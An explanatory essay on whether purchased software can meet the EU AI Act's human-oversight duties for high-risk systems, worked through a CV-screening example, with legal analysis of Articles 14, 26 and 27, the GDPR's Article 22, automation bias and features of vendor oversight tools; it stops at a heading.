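# Can meaningful human oversight of AI be bought as off-the-shelf software?

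## The duty, the product and the people involved

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the monitoring of an AI system by people who can understand it, reject its outputs and stop it. Legislators require it where software takes part in decisions that can do serious harm, for instance in hiring, lending or medicine. Among the most detailed rules are those of the European Union's AI Act, a regulation of 2024 that places special requirements on a class of "high-risk" systems. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

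Under *Article 14* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The rules for high-risk systems start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

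Software companies already sell products for this duty. The compliance software company OneTrust advertises a system that produces "enforcement-ready evidence by default". Armadillo, a small vendor with a tool for logging reviews, tells customers: "Meet EU AI Act Article 14. Pass your next audit." These advertisements are good evidence of what vendors offer, but no evidence that the products deliver it.

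The difficulty lies in the word "effectively". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", such as preventing harm. A company can have a complete record of approvals without effective oversight if the people who gave them would have approved whatever the system showed them.

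Langer and colleagues describe two ways in which an inspector could check compliance with the duty. One is a checklist of items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer knows the danger of relying too much on the system. The other is a trial in which overseers work with the system for a set time while investigators observe whether they notice its errors, step in when they should and override the right outputs. Checklists are cheap, but an inspector using one can approve oversight that does not work. Trials are expensive, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

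An off-the-shelf product can clearly help a company through the checklist, but it is much harder to say whether it can help with the trial. DLA Piper, a law firm, already expects that employers with screening tools will have to show how the human element works in practice, not only in policy documents.

### An employer, a recruiter and two suppliers

An employer that receives 300 applications for a vacancy might sort them with an AI system bought from a company that specialises in recruitment software. The system scores each CV and recommends that the employer invite or reject the applicant. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use.

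The employer then buys an oversight package from another company. The package queues each recommendation, shows it to a recruiter with buttons to accept or override it, and records who pressed which button and when. One well-qualified applicant spent three years working abroad. The screening system treats those years as a gap in employment and recommends rejection, a mistake the recruiter is supposed to catch.

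The Act has terms for most of these parties. The company behind the screening system is the provider. *Article 3*, in the Commission's online edition, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

The recruiter is the overseer. Under *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. In law, a natural person is a human being as opposed to a company, so no program can hold the post, but the employer can buy help for the overseer. The Act does not specify which employee that should be. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody else settles this either, and that the job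 usually falls to someone the company already employed.

The seller of the oversight package has no such settled place. Article 3 groups providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors as "operators". A firm that only sells oversight software to employers is not obviously any of these, unless its own product counts as an AI system. The nearest provision is Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it to agree in writing on matters such as information and technical access. According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, the purpose is to let providers that depend on suppliers meet their own duties. The provision fits the example badly, because the employer bought the package and the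 screening company may not even know about it.

### Before, during or after the decision

The recruiter could do the checking at different moments, and the word "oversight" covers all of them.

In the example, the recruiter approves each output, so no rejection letter goes out until the recruiter has decided on it. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, calls this "human in the loop" in a non-binding guide and usually recommends it for high-risk uses, even where there are many decisions to check. At two minutes a CV, however, checking 300 applications takes ten hours.

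Alternatively, the recommendations take effect automatically while someone monitors the running system. That person might see on a dashboard that the rejection rate has doubled since Tuesday and halt the system. They can notice a pattern that a colleague reading one CV after another would probably miss, but they will almost certainly overlook the single applicant with the years abroad. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind because the person can still step in before an output takes effect, which someone monitoring the system can do only if the alarm comes before the letters go out.

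Someone can also review decisions afterwards, for example by rereading fifty of last month's rejections. Such a review can uncover systematic faults, but by then the employer may have filled the vacancy. AESIA does not particularly recommend this form of oversight for high-risk uses, because harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse.

AESIA calls later review "human on the loop", but many other writers use that phrase for live monitoring, so buyers who see it in a brochure can't tell what it means until the seller explains it. AESIA also wants a "human in command" in every case, a person with ultimate responsibility for how the organisation uses the system and for the critical decisions. In the example, that might be the head of personnel, who can decide to go back to reading CVs by hand.

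### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, explain what overseers such as the recruiter need in order to catch errors such as the wrong rejection. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they take reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They reason that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if the person knows of both the risk and the action, is able to carry the action out, and wants to.

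On this account, an overseer is effective "if and only if" they have causal power, epistemic access (access to the relevant knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. On the same account, the first three together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness can be summarised as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

**Causal power** is "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to whatever part of the world matters. The power needed depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider. An overseer who can only observe has no causal power. Nor does one who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or actions that the workplace ignores by default.

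In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The oversight package in the example includes an override button. The button is a pseudo-option if the screening system has already sent the rejection letter when the recruiter presses the button, or if the hiring manager looks only at the system's original ranking. Can a vendor guarantee that pressing the button can change the outcome, or does that depend on how the employer arranges its hiring?

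**Epistemic access** means that the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what an intervention would lead to, though this knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Some of it may be social or cultural. For example, our recruiter has to know what three years at a foreign firm are worth.

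A package could display explanations, confidence scores or past error rates. Since it comes from a separate company, it can display only what the screening system makes available to it, so the technical access in Article 25 would matter. It is also an open question how much the recruiter would learn from this information.

One reason it might not is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The recruiter sees the word "reject", glances at the CV or doesn't look at it at all, and confirms the rejection.

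From 2017, the Durham Constabulary in England used a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone does not establish bias, because officers using their own judgment could also agree most of the time with a tool that is usually right. Telling the two apart requires knowing what officers did when the tool was wrong.

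An overseer has **self-control**, as Sterz and colleagues define it, if they "can decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and then carry it out. This takes attention as well as willpower. Their example is someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. Lack of sleep has the same effect. A recruiter faces this risk when reading the two-hundredth CV on a Friday afternoon. Software could cap the length of the queue or force a break, but an employer with a vacancy to fill could raise the cap.

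The overseer must have **fitting intentions**, or "intentions that are fitting for their role", which means wanting to reduce the risks with due regard for the interests of everyone concerned. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. Even if this person has full power, knowledge and self-control, the oversight is ineffective or worse.

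In their more ordinary case, a personnel manager has to correct unfairness in the system's output and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. The recruiter in our example is in the same position, because the recruiter has to both check the screening system and fill the vacancy.

The package could even worsen overseers' intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may let an output stand when they think they could not explain the change well. A form that demands a written reason for "override" but none for "accept" would have that flaw. However, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely,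 though designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. A product might therefore have some influence on intentions. Sterz and colleagues note that the AI Act has hardly any direct equivalent of the condition that overseers have the right intentions, because it regulates what people do and not what they intend.

The same paper lists sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, and marks which conditions each one usually affects. Five concern technical design, such as options to intervene and displays that make outputs easier to interpret. These five affect causal power or knowledge, but not self-control or intentions, whereas training affects all four conditions. If that is right, a product's technical features affect only two of the four conditions, which is not enough under a definition that requires all four. But the list is drawn from argument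 and earlier literature, and the paper does not claim that it is complete and acknowledges that parts of it need considerable empirical research.

They also leave the thresholds vague on purpose, because effectiveness comes in degrees and how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the context. They say an overseer's knowledge is sufficient when it is enough to achieve the overseer's relevant objectives. The recruiter's objective is to catch wrong rejections, such as that of the applicant who worked abroad. Nobody can tell from the package's screens or feature list whether the recruiter knows enough to do this, so someone has to count how many of the wrong rejections the recruiter catches.

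## What the law requires and whom it binds

Under the AI Act, the provider must build a system that people can oversee effectively, and the deployer must assign suitable people to oversee it. How well this oversight must work depends on the word "effectively", which the Act does not define. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum detection rate, the share of a system's wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong.

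### Which systems, and from when

The duty applies only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, placing a person between a system and the decision does not change the system's classification. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the draft, a system's class depends on its intended purpose and area of use. Human involvement changes neither, and every high-risk system must have human oversight anyway. The screening system in the example is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter confirms every rejection.

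Article 6(3) provides a narrower exception for systems in the fields listed in Annex III. Such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already completed. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft, the type of human involvement may help a provider show that its system meets one of these conditions. Merely adding a requirement for human involvement does not exempt the system. A system that profiles people cannot use the exception, and scoring applicants from their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling.

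Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a gap in the exception. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, and no authority reviews that decision before the system goes on sale. People may rely too heavily even on a system that is only meant to support them, but Article 14 does not apply if the provider has declared the system exempt.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It moved the date for Annex III uses back sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products back a year, to 2 August 2028.

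A system put on the market before its compliance date is subject to the high-risk rules only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that keeps using a screening system from 2026 could therefore have no duties under Article 26 for years. It is unclear how long a product can stay outside the rules if its maker keeps updating it.

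### What the provider must build

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's edition, sets the basic requirement that a system, including its interface, allow effective oversight. This requirement concerns what overseers *can* do with the system, so a screening company could meet it even if a customer's recruiter approves everything unread.

The purpose of human oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Recruiters who confirm recommendations without opening the CV are arguably misusing the system in a way that any seller of screening software can foresee.

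Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

In either case the provider identifies the measure, which matters to anyone selling a separate oversight package. Suppose the screening company's instructions require a recruiter to review every rejection before the letter goes out. The employer can then use the package to organise that review. If the instructions include no such requirement, the package is the employer's own addition. It may be useful, but it does not make up for the provider's failure to plan adequate oversight.

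Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The recruiter would need to know, for example, that the screening system handles careers abroad badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools and methods are available. A score of 62 means little to a recruiter who doesn't know what the system has scored.
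- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state. For a screening system, this could mean that no more rejection letters go out until someone restarts it.

The items on understanding, awareness and interpretation largely correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and those on overriding and stopping largely correspond to what they call causal power. Nothing on the list gives the recruiter time to use these abilities.

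Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 14 does not specify a number of overseers anywhere else. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems. Software could send each match to two people and hide one person's verdict from the other, but the deployer would still have to find and train both people.

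### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable overseers and to use the system according to its instructions. The article does not define the competence, training, authority and support that overseers need. Support might include enough time to review each CV, but the article sets no minimum time.

According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who is assigned to oversee the system, but not whether that person has the training or authority to do it.

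The European Union's 2026 regulation relaxed a related duty in Article 4, which had required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The regulation did not change Article 26, so employers still have to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems.

Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the provider's oversight measures, so they can use bought tools. It seems they can also use outside reviewers, since the article requires natural persons but not employees.

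Some of the deployer's other duties bear on oversight. The employer must monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it is using the system on them. It must also keep the logs that the high-risk system generates automatically for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. The oversight package's own record of who took which action may not count as such a log, because another product generates it, so an employer would be wise to keep both.

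Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess and price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives examples of public services, including education, healthcare, social services and housing. A city council that uses a system to screen job applicants would have to make the assessment, but a furniture manufacturer that uses the same system would not.

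The assessment must contain "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures", along with the risks to the people affected and what the deployer will do if those risks materialise. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, on a form that the EU's AI Office must develop. A compliance product could fill in much of that form. Article 27 does not require the deployer to measure whether the oversight it describes catches errors.

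### Suppliers, fines and the attempt to hand over the duty

The same oversight package can fall under different rules depending on who buys it. If the screening company buys it and builds it into its own system, the package becomes a component of a high-risk system, and Article 25(4) requires the company and its supplier to make a written agreement. The European Commission's amended text sets the "generally acknowledged state of the art" as the standard for the information and assistance they agree on. Suppliers that make tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

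An employer that buys the package separately probably cannot rely on Article 25(4). It could negotiate similar terms in its own contracts, such as a requirement that the screening company pass on confidence scores for the package to display, but the Act would not oblige the company to agree.

Under Article 99, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, providers and deployers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €1 billion thus risks a fine of up to €30 million, and a small company with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000.

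Since the 2026 amendment, the same fines apply to breaches of Article 25(4) by "providers and operators". A supplier that sells only oversight components does not clearly belong to either group, so the fines may not apply to it. They do not cover breaches of Article 27, but member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act by operators, so national law may punish a failure to carry out the impact assessment that Article 27 requires.

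| Party in the example | Main duty concerning oversight | Upper limit of EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| Screening company (provider) | Build in or identify oversight measures and enable the five abilities (Article 14) | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Employer (deployer) | Assign and support suitable overseers, follow the instructions, monitor the system (Article 26) | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
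| Employer that is a public body or provides public services | Also describe its oversight measures in an impact assessment (Article 27) | None specified; national penalties possible |
| Supplier whose tool the screening company builds in | Agree in writing on information and technical access (Article 25(4)) | €15 million or 3% of turnover, if the supplier counts as an operator |
| Seller of a separate package to the employer | No specific duty, unless its product is itself a regulated AI system | None specified |

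Article 26 places the duty on the employer, as the deployer, and contains no clause that lets the package's supplier take it on. The employer could negotiate a contract that makes the supplier compensate it for a fine, as far as national law permits, but the regulator would still pursue the employer. Having bought the software would be a weak defence if the recruiter lacked training or authority.

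The purchase could still count in the employer's favour. When authorities set a fine, they must consider how responsible the company was, given the technical and organisational measures it took, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. An employer that bought a good tool and trained people to use it would presumably fare better than one that did nothing. But the tool's records could hurt an employer that saw on its dashboard that nobody was reading the CVs and carried on anyway.

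A vendor can also acquire duties. Under Article 25(1), anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider. The original provider loses that status but has to cooperate, for example by disclosing the system's known limitations and failure modes. The rule on rebranding lets the parties allocate the obligations differently by contract. These provisions concern the provider's duties, and the employer remains the deployer.

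An oversight package that uses AI to decide which CVs should get a second look could itself become part of the high-risk system that someone has to oversee. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person.

### Who answers for automation bias

The AI Act's clause on automation bias is unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other bias of this kind. The clause has been in the text since the Commission's draft of April 2021, but they found little in the legislative history to explain it.

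Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the Act makes providers responsible for automation bias, which occurs on the deployer's premises. Its suspected causes include interface design, tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The screening company controls the interface and the instructions, but not how many CVs the recruiter gets each day. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a "tense asymmetry" in the published version of their article.

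Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but deployers plausibly share the duty to guard against it. If the legislator thought the bias important enough to name elsewhere, then the "necessary" training and support should include what overseers need to resist it. This is an interpretation, and a deployer could object that the legislator would have repeated the clause on automation bias in Article 26 if it had meant to bind deployers.

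On a narrow reading, the provider only has to inform overseers about automation bias. The screening company could comply with a paragraph in the manual or a reminder on the screen. The wording gives this reading some support, since the provider must *enable* overseers to remain *aware* of a *possible* tendency, and the Act nowhere requires that tendency to weaken. The narrow reading also seems fair to providers, who cannot supervise their customers' staff and would otherwise risk a fine because an employer gave its recruiter too much work.

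Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will adopt this reading, and they reject it. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so in their view everything a provider does under the article, including its efforts to raise awareness, must legally be judged by its effectiveness. If nobody assesses whether a warning has made overseers more aware, the requirement becomes meaningless. They would therefore interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that actually make automation bias less likely.

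Their reading fits the purpose of the article better, since a warning that changes nothing does not reduce any risk. It is less convincing if it makes the provider responsible for every recruiter who overlooks an error. Article 14(1) requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, and a provider could reasonably be held responsible for only that. It would have to show that competent people with adequate time catch errors when they use its interface and follow its instructions. The employer would be responsible for providing those people and conditions. No court can settle the matter before the rules apply.

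Whichever reading prevails, a violation will be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and courts do establish states of mind, such as criminal intent. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single wrong decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it. The recruiter who rejected the applicant with the years abroad may have trusted the system too much, or may rate foreign experience as low as the system does. To tell which, an investigator would need to examine many decisions and preferably run an experiment. Re-enacting the oversight process would probably cost too much.

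They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions, the information given to overseers and the time stamps of their decisions. If the log shows that the recruiter confirmed forty rejections in four minutes, a psychologist can give useful evidence about the recruiter's attention. An oversight package could supply this evidence, which may count against the employer.

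It can also be unclear which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider treats a hiring system as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's (0.30 / 0.40), so the result fails the provider's test. If the system had selected one more woman, the rates would have been equal. An overseer might sensibly conclude that such a small difference proves nothing. The provider's threshold does not settle the legal question either, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on statistics. If the overseer, provider and judge can disagree about the right answer, it is hard to say that the overseer deviated from it out of bias.

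This objection is weaker when the facts are clear. The CV lists the years abroad, so treating them as a gap in employment is an error by any standard.

People can also distrust a system that is right, but the Act warns only of relying too much on one. A cautious provider might therefore encourage overseers to doubt its system's outputs, for example by notifying them that a result may be unreliable. The employer would bear the cost of unnecessary corrections, and some applicants would lose their places because a recruiter overrode a correct recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislator may have accepted such errors in order to keep humans in charge of decisions. To make the clause less vague, they propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias.

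### When a human decision still counts as automated

Data protection law already applies, so employers cannot wait until 2027 to address human oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of such a decision. The right has exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent.

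Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person to the process. The EU's data protection authorities foresaw this, and their guidelines on automated decisions, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, require human oversight to be meaningful and more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

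In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored people on how likely they were to meet their payment obligations. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving the applicant's score. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it.

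As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. On this reading, the screening company and the employer could fulfil their duties under Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still subject the applicant to an automated decision under the GDPR. The employer would normally answer for this because it controls how it uses the applicants' data, whereas a company that only supplies the system usually has no influence over that.

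EU data protection bodies were more optimistic in a 2021 joint opinion, writing that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. The two positions are compatible if "qualified" means that the reviewer forms their own judgment. But Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

The European Union's 2026 regulation amended the AI Act and the EU's regulations on civil aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR, which contains Article 22. The Commission had proposed a new wording of Article 22 in a separate package in November 2025.

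The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in national law when it left the EU, but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government may specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

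The British Act also permits more automation than before. It still strictly limits automation of significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A company may fully automate other significant decisions if it provides safeguards, including information about the decision, a chance to contest it and human intervention on request.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described meaningful review in AI guidance that predates the Act. It expects reviewers to examine a recommendation actively and not apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it against all available data and any additional factors. For the recruiter, this would mean reading the CV and being able to put the applicant who spent years abroad back on the list.

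In Britain, an employer whose recruiter falls short of this has made an automated decision and must give the applicant the safeguards. In the EU, the same employer may have infringed Article 22 of the GDPR. From December 2027, it may also infringe Article 26 of the AI Act if the recruiter lacks the necessary competence, training, authority or support.

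## What oversight software can do

Under the AI Act, the recruiter should be able to understand, override and stop the screening system. Oversight software offers six main functions to help with this: approval queues, displays of confidence and reasons, monitoring with alerts, override and stop controls, decision logs, and dashboards that match a company's documents to articles of law.

### Approval queues

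An approval queue takes in an AI system's outputs and a rule for choosing among them. It sends the chosen outputs to reviewers as tasks and returns their answers.

Amazon Augmented AI (A2I), a product of Amazon's cloud company AWS, sends a model's predictions to human reviewers. According to AWS, the customer can choose to send only the predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold, or to send a random sample.

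A confidence threshold can miss errors because a system can be confident and wrong. If the screening system is 97% confident in rejecting the applicant who worked abroad and the threshold is 90%, the recruiter never sees the case. A random sample of 10% ignores confidence, but it gives this applicant only a one in ten chance of human review. The employer in the example avoids both problems by queuing every recommendation, but reading the 300 CVs then takes ten hours.

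For a custom workflow, the AWS customer writes the code that decides which cases need review. The customer also chooses the reviewers, who can be its own employees, staff of an outside company or workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. An employer can therefore buy the reviewers' work along with the review queue, but A2I will send a CV to a reviewer whether or not that person has ever hired anyone.

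### Displays of confidence and reasons

A display shows the reviewer which features of a case influenced the model's output. IBM's *Explaining model transactions* describes three methods that its Watson OpenScale service uses.

- LIME examines up to 5,000 similar cases to find the features that matter most for this one.
- SHAP divides the credit for a result among the features. Each feature's value is its average marginal contribution across all possible groups of features, and the values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. If the baseline score is 60 and the applicant scores 38, the values must add up to −22, for instance −30 for a gap in employment, +5 for qualifications and +3 for languages.
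- Contrastive explanations show how far the values could change without altering the outcome, and how small a change would alter it. For some models, reviewers can also change values themselves, so a recruiter could set the gap to zero and see whether "reject" becomes "invite".

A display can accurately show how a system scored an applicant even when the system has the facts wrong. "Employment gap, −30" correctly shows what lowered the score, but the applicant had no gap, and the recruiter will find that out only by reading the CV.

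Users can also misread the numbers. IBM's *Explaining transactions* describes the "confidence level" shown in an older version of the product as the service's confidence in its own analysis. A recruiter who sees 95% beside the word "reject" could easily take it for the probability that the rejection is right.

Methods like these also need the model's output for many altered versions of a case, and a separate oversight package can't get those outputs unless the screening company lets it query the model. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a reviewer may not understand the system even when the explanation is good.

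### Monitoring and alerts

Monitoring software checks a stream of inputs and outputs against set limits and raises an alert when one crosses a limit. IBM's *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance* describes preset thresholds that trigger alerts for hate speech or profanity in the inputs and outputs of generative AI. The product also tracks quality and drift, a gradual change in a system's data or performance.

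Oversight software can raise alerts only about things someone has decided to measure. If an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, a limit on the rejection rate would reveal a sudden doubling in rejections. But it would miss a system that had misread foreign careers from the start, because the rate would not change. The employer could compare the rejection rates of applicants with and without experience abroad, but someone would first have to suspect a problem. Measuring the quality of the decisions is harder still, since the employer seldom learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

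Oversight tools can break down too. Gaube and colleagues give the example of data that arrives late, which would delay the alert.

### Override and stop controls

These controls take a command from the overseer and pass it to the AI system, which should then change one decision or halt altogether.

WalkMe sells software that adds guidance and controls on top of a company's existing applications. WalkMe's *AI Human Oversight* (2026) recommends that an override take "three steps or fewer" and that a short explanation appear where the reviewer makes the decision. The advice is sensible, although WalkMe cites no experiment to support the three-step limit. WalkMe also advertises that its product works without changes to the underlying AI system, which makes it easy to install, but a stop button on top of an application can halt the AI system only if that system accepts the command.

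In *Presence Isn't Oversight*, an article for the chatbot company ServisBOT, O'Neill distinguishes between taking over a single conversation, reviewing the AI's replies, and halting the whole system. O'Neill reports that the ability to halt the system is the one contact centres most often lack. ServisBOT sells all three, so the article is not neutral, but the Act also lists overriding and stopping separately. If the recruiter overrides one wrong rejection, for example, the system will still reject the next applicant with a foreign career.

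AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation whichever form of oversight a company chooses, and mentions a continuity plan for resuming the work. An employer that halts the system after 180 of 300 letters are sent needs to know who received one. Stopping is harder with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks might not work for them, partly because some of their actions are irreversible.

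### Decision logs

Oversight software can record events as they happen. AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data* lists what A2I can store about a review: the original request, the model's response, the conditions that sent the case to a person, the reviewer's answer and ID, and the times the reviewer accepted and submitted the task. In one of AWS's examples, the reviewer submits a task 43 seconds after accepting it, and A2I counts 40.5 of those seconds as active work.

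A log contains only what its designers thought to capture. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) describes a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether, six months later, the hospital could show what was on the screen, which version of the model produced the recommendation, and whether the doctor could still intervene. Another participant, Royce Priem, replies that nobody can reconstruct some of these facts unless the software captured them at the time. This problem can arise with A2I, because the model response it stores may include information that the reviewer never saw.

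Some products make logs hard to alter unnoticed. Vaara, an open-source tool, links each entry to the one before it with a digital fingerprint, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. This protects the record from later tampering but does not ensure that the original entry was true.

### Dashboards that map documents to the law

IBM (2024) claims that functions of its governance product "map directly to specific articles of the EU AI Act". Such products turn documents, settings and reports of completed tasks into a list of legal requirements with a status for each.

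Microsoft's Compliance Manager, a large example, has ready-made templates for more than 360 regulations, including the AI Act. Each template contains controls and the actions needed to fulfil them. According to Microsoft's *Build and manage assessments in Compliance Manager*, a control counts as passed if at least one action has passed and the company has marked the rest "out of scope". A company that adds a service Microsoft does not list, which could well be a small vendor's screening system, has to carry out and test the actions manually.

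Microsoft's Compliance Manager awards points for completed actions on a published scale. A preventative action that nobody can bypass earns 27 points, while a detective action that depends on people following a policy earns one. A technical block on unreviewed rejection letters would presumably earn 27, and a policy requiring recruiters to reread old rejections for mistakes would earn one. A company can therefore have a high score even if its recruiters read very little.

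Microsoft warns customers not to treat its recommendations as a guarantee of compliance. Its *Establish AI Compliance Documentation* assigns the documentation work to administrators and compliance teams and lists end users as "not affected". This makes the software easier to roll out, but it also means that a recruiter goes on reviewing CVs as before.

### One recommendation, from score to record

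An applicant who worked abroad for three years submits a CV. The screening system wrongly classifies those years as an employment gap, gives the applicant a score of 38 out of 100 and recommends rejection.

The oversight package receives the score, the recommendation and the reason, "employment gap: 36 months". It puts the case in the recruiter's queue and signals the screening system to hold the letter. This works only if the screening company has built a connection that lets another product hold letters.

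The recruiter opens the case and sees the recommendation beside the CV. The CV lists an employer in Toronto for the three years in question. The recruiter presses "override" and types "employed abroad, no gap".

The package then sends the new decision to the screening system, which should move the applicant to the interview list and confirm the change. Without that confirmation, the employer could have a record of an override that never took effect.

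Finally, the package stores the CV, the score, the reason shown, both decisions, the recruiter's name and note, and the times. AESIA also recommends recording the action the system proposed and the one the person took.

The recruiter found the error by reading the CV. If the recruiter had pressed "accept" without reading it, the package would have queued, displayed and stored the case in the same way.

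### The functions against Article 14(4)

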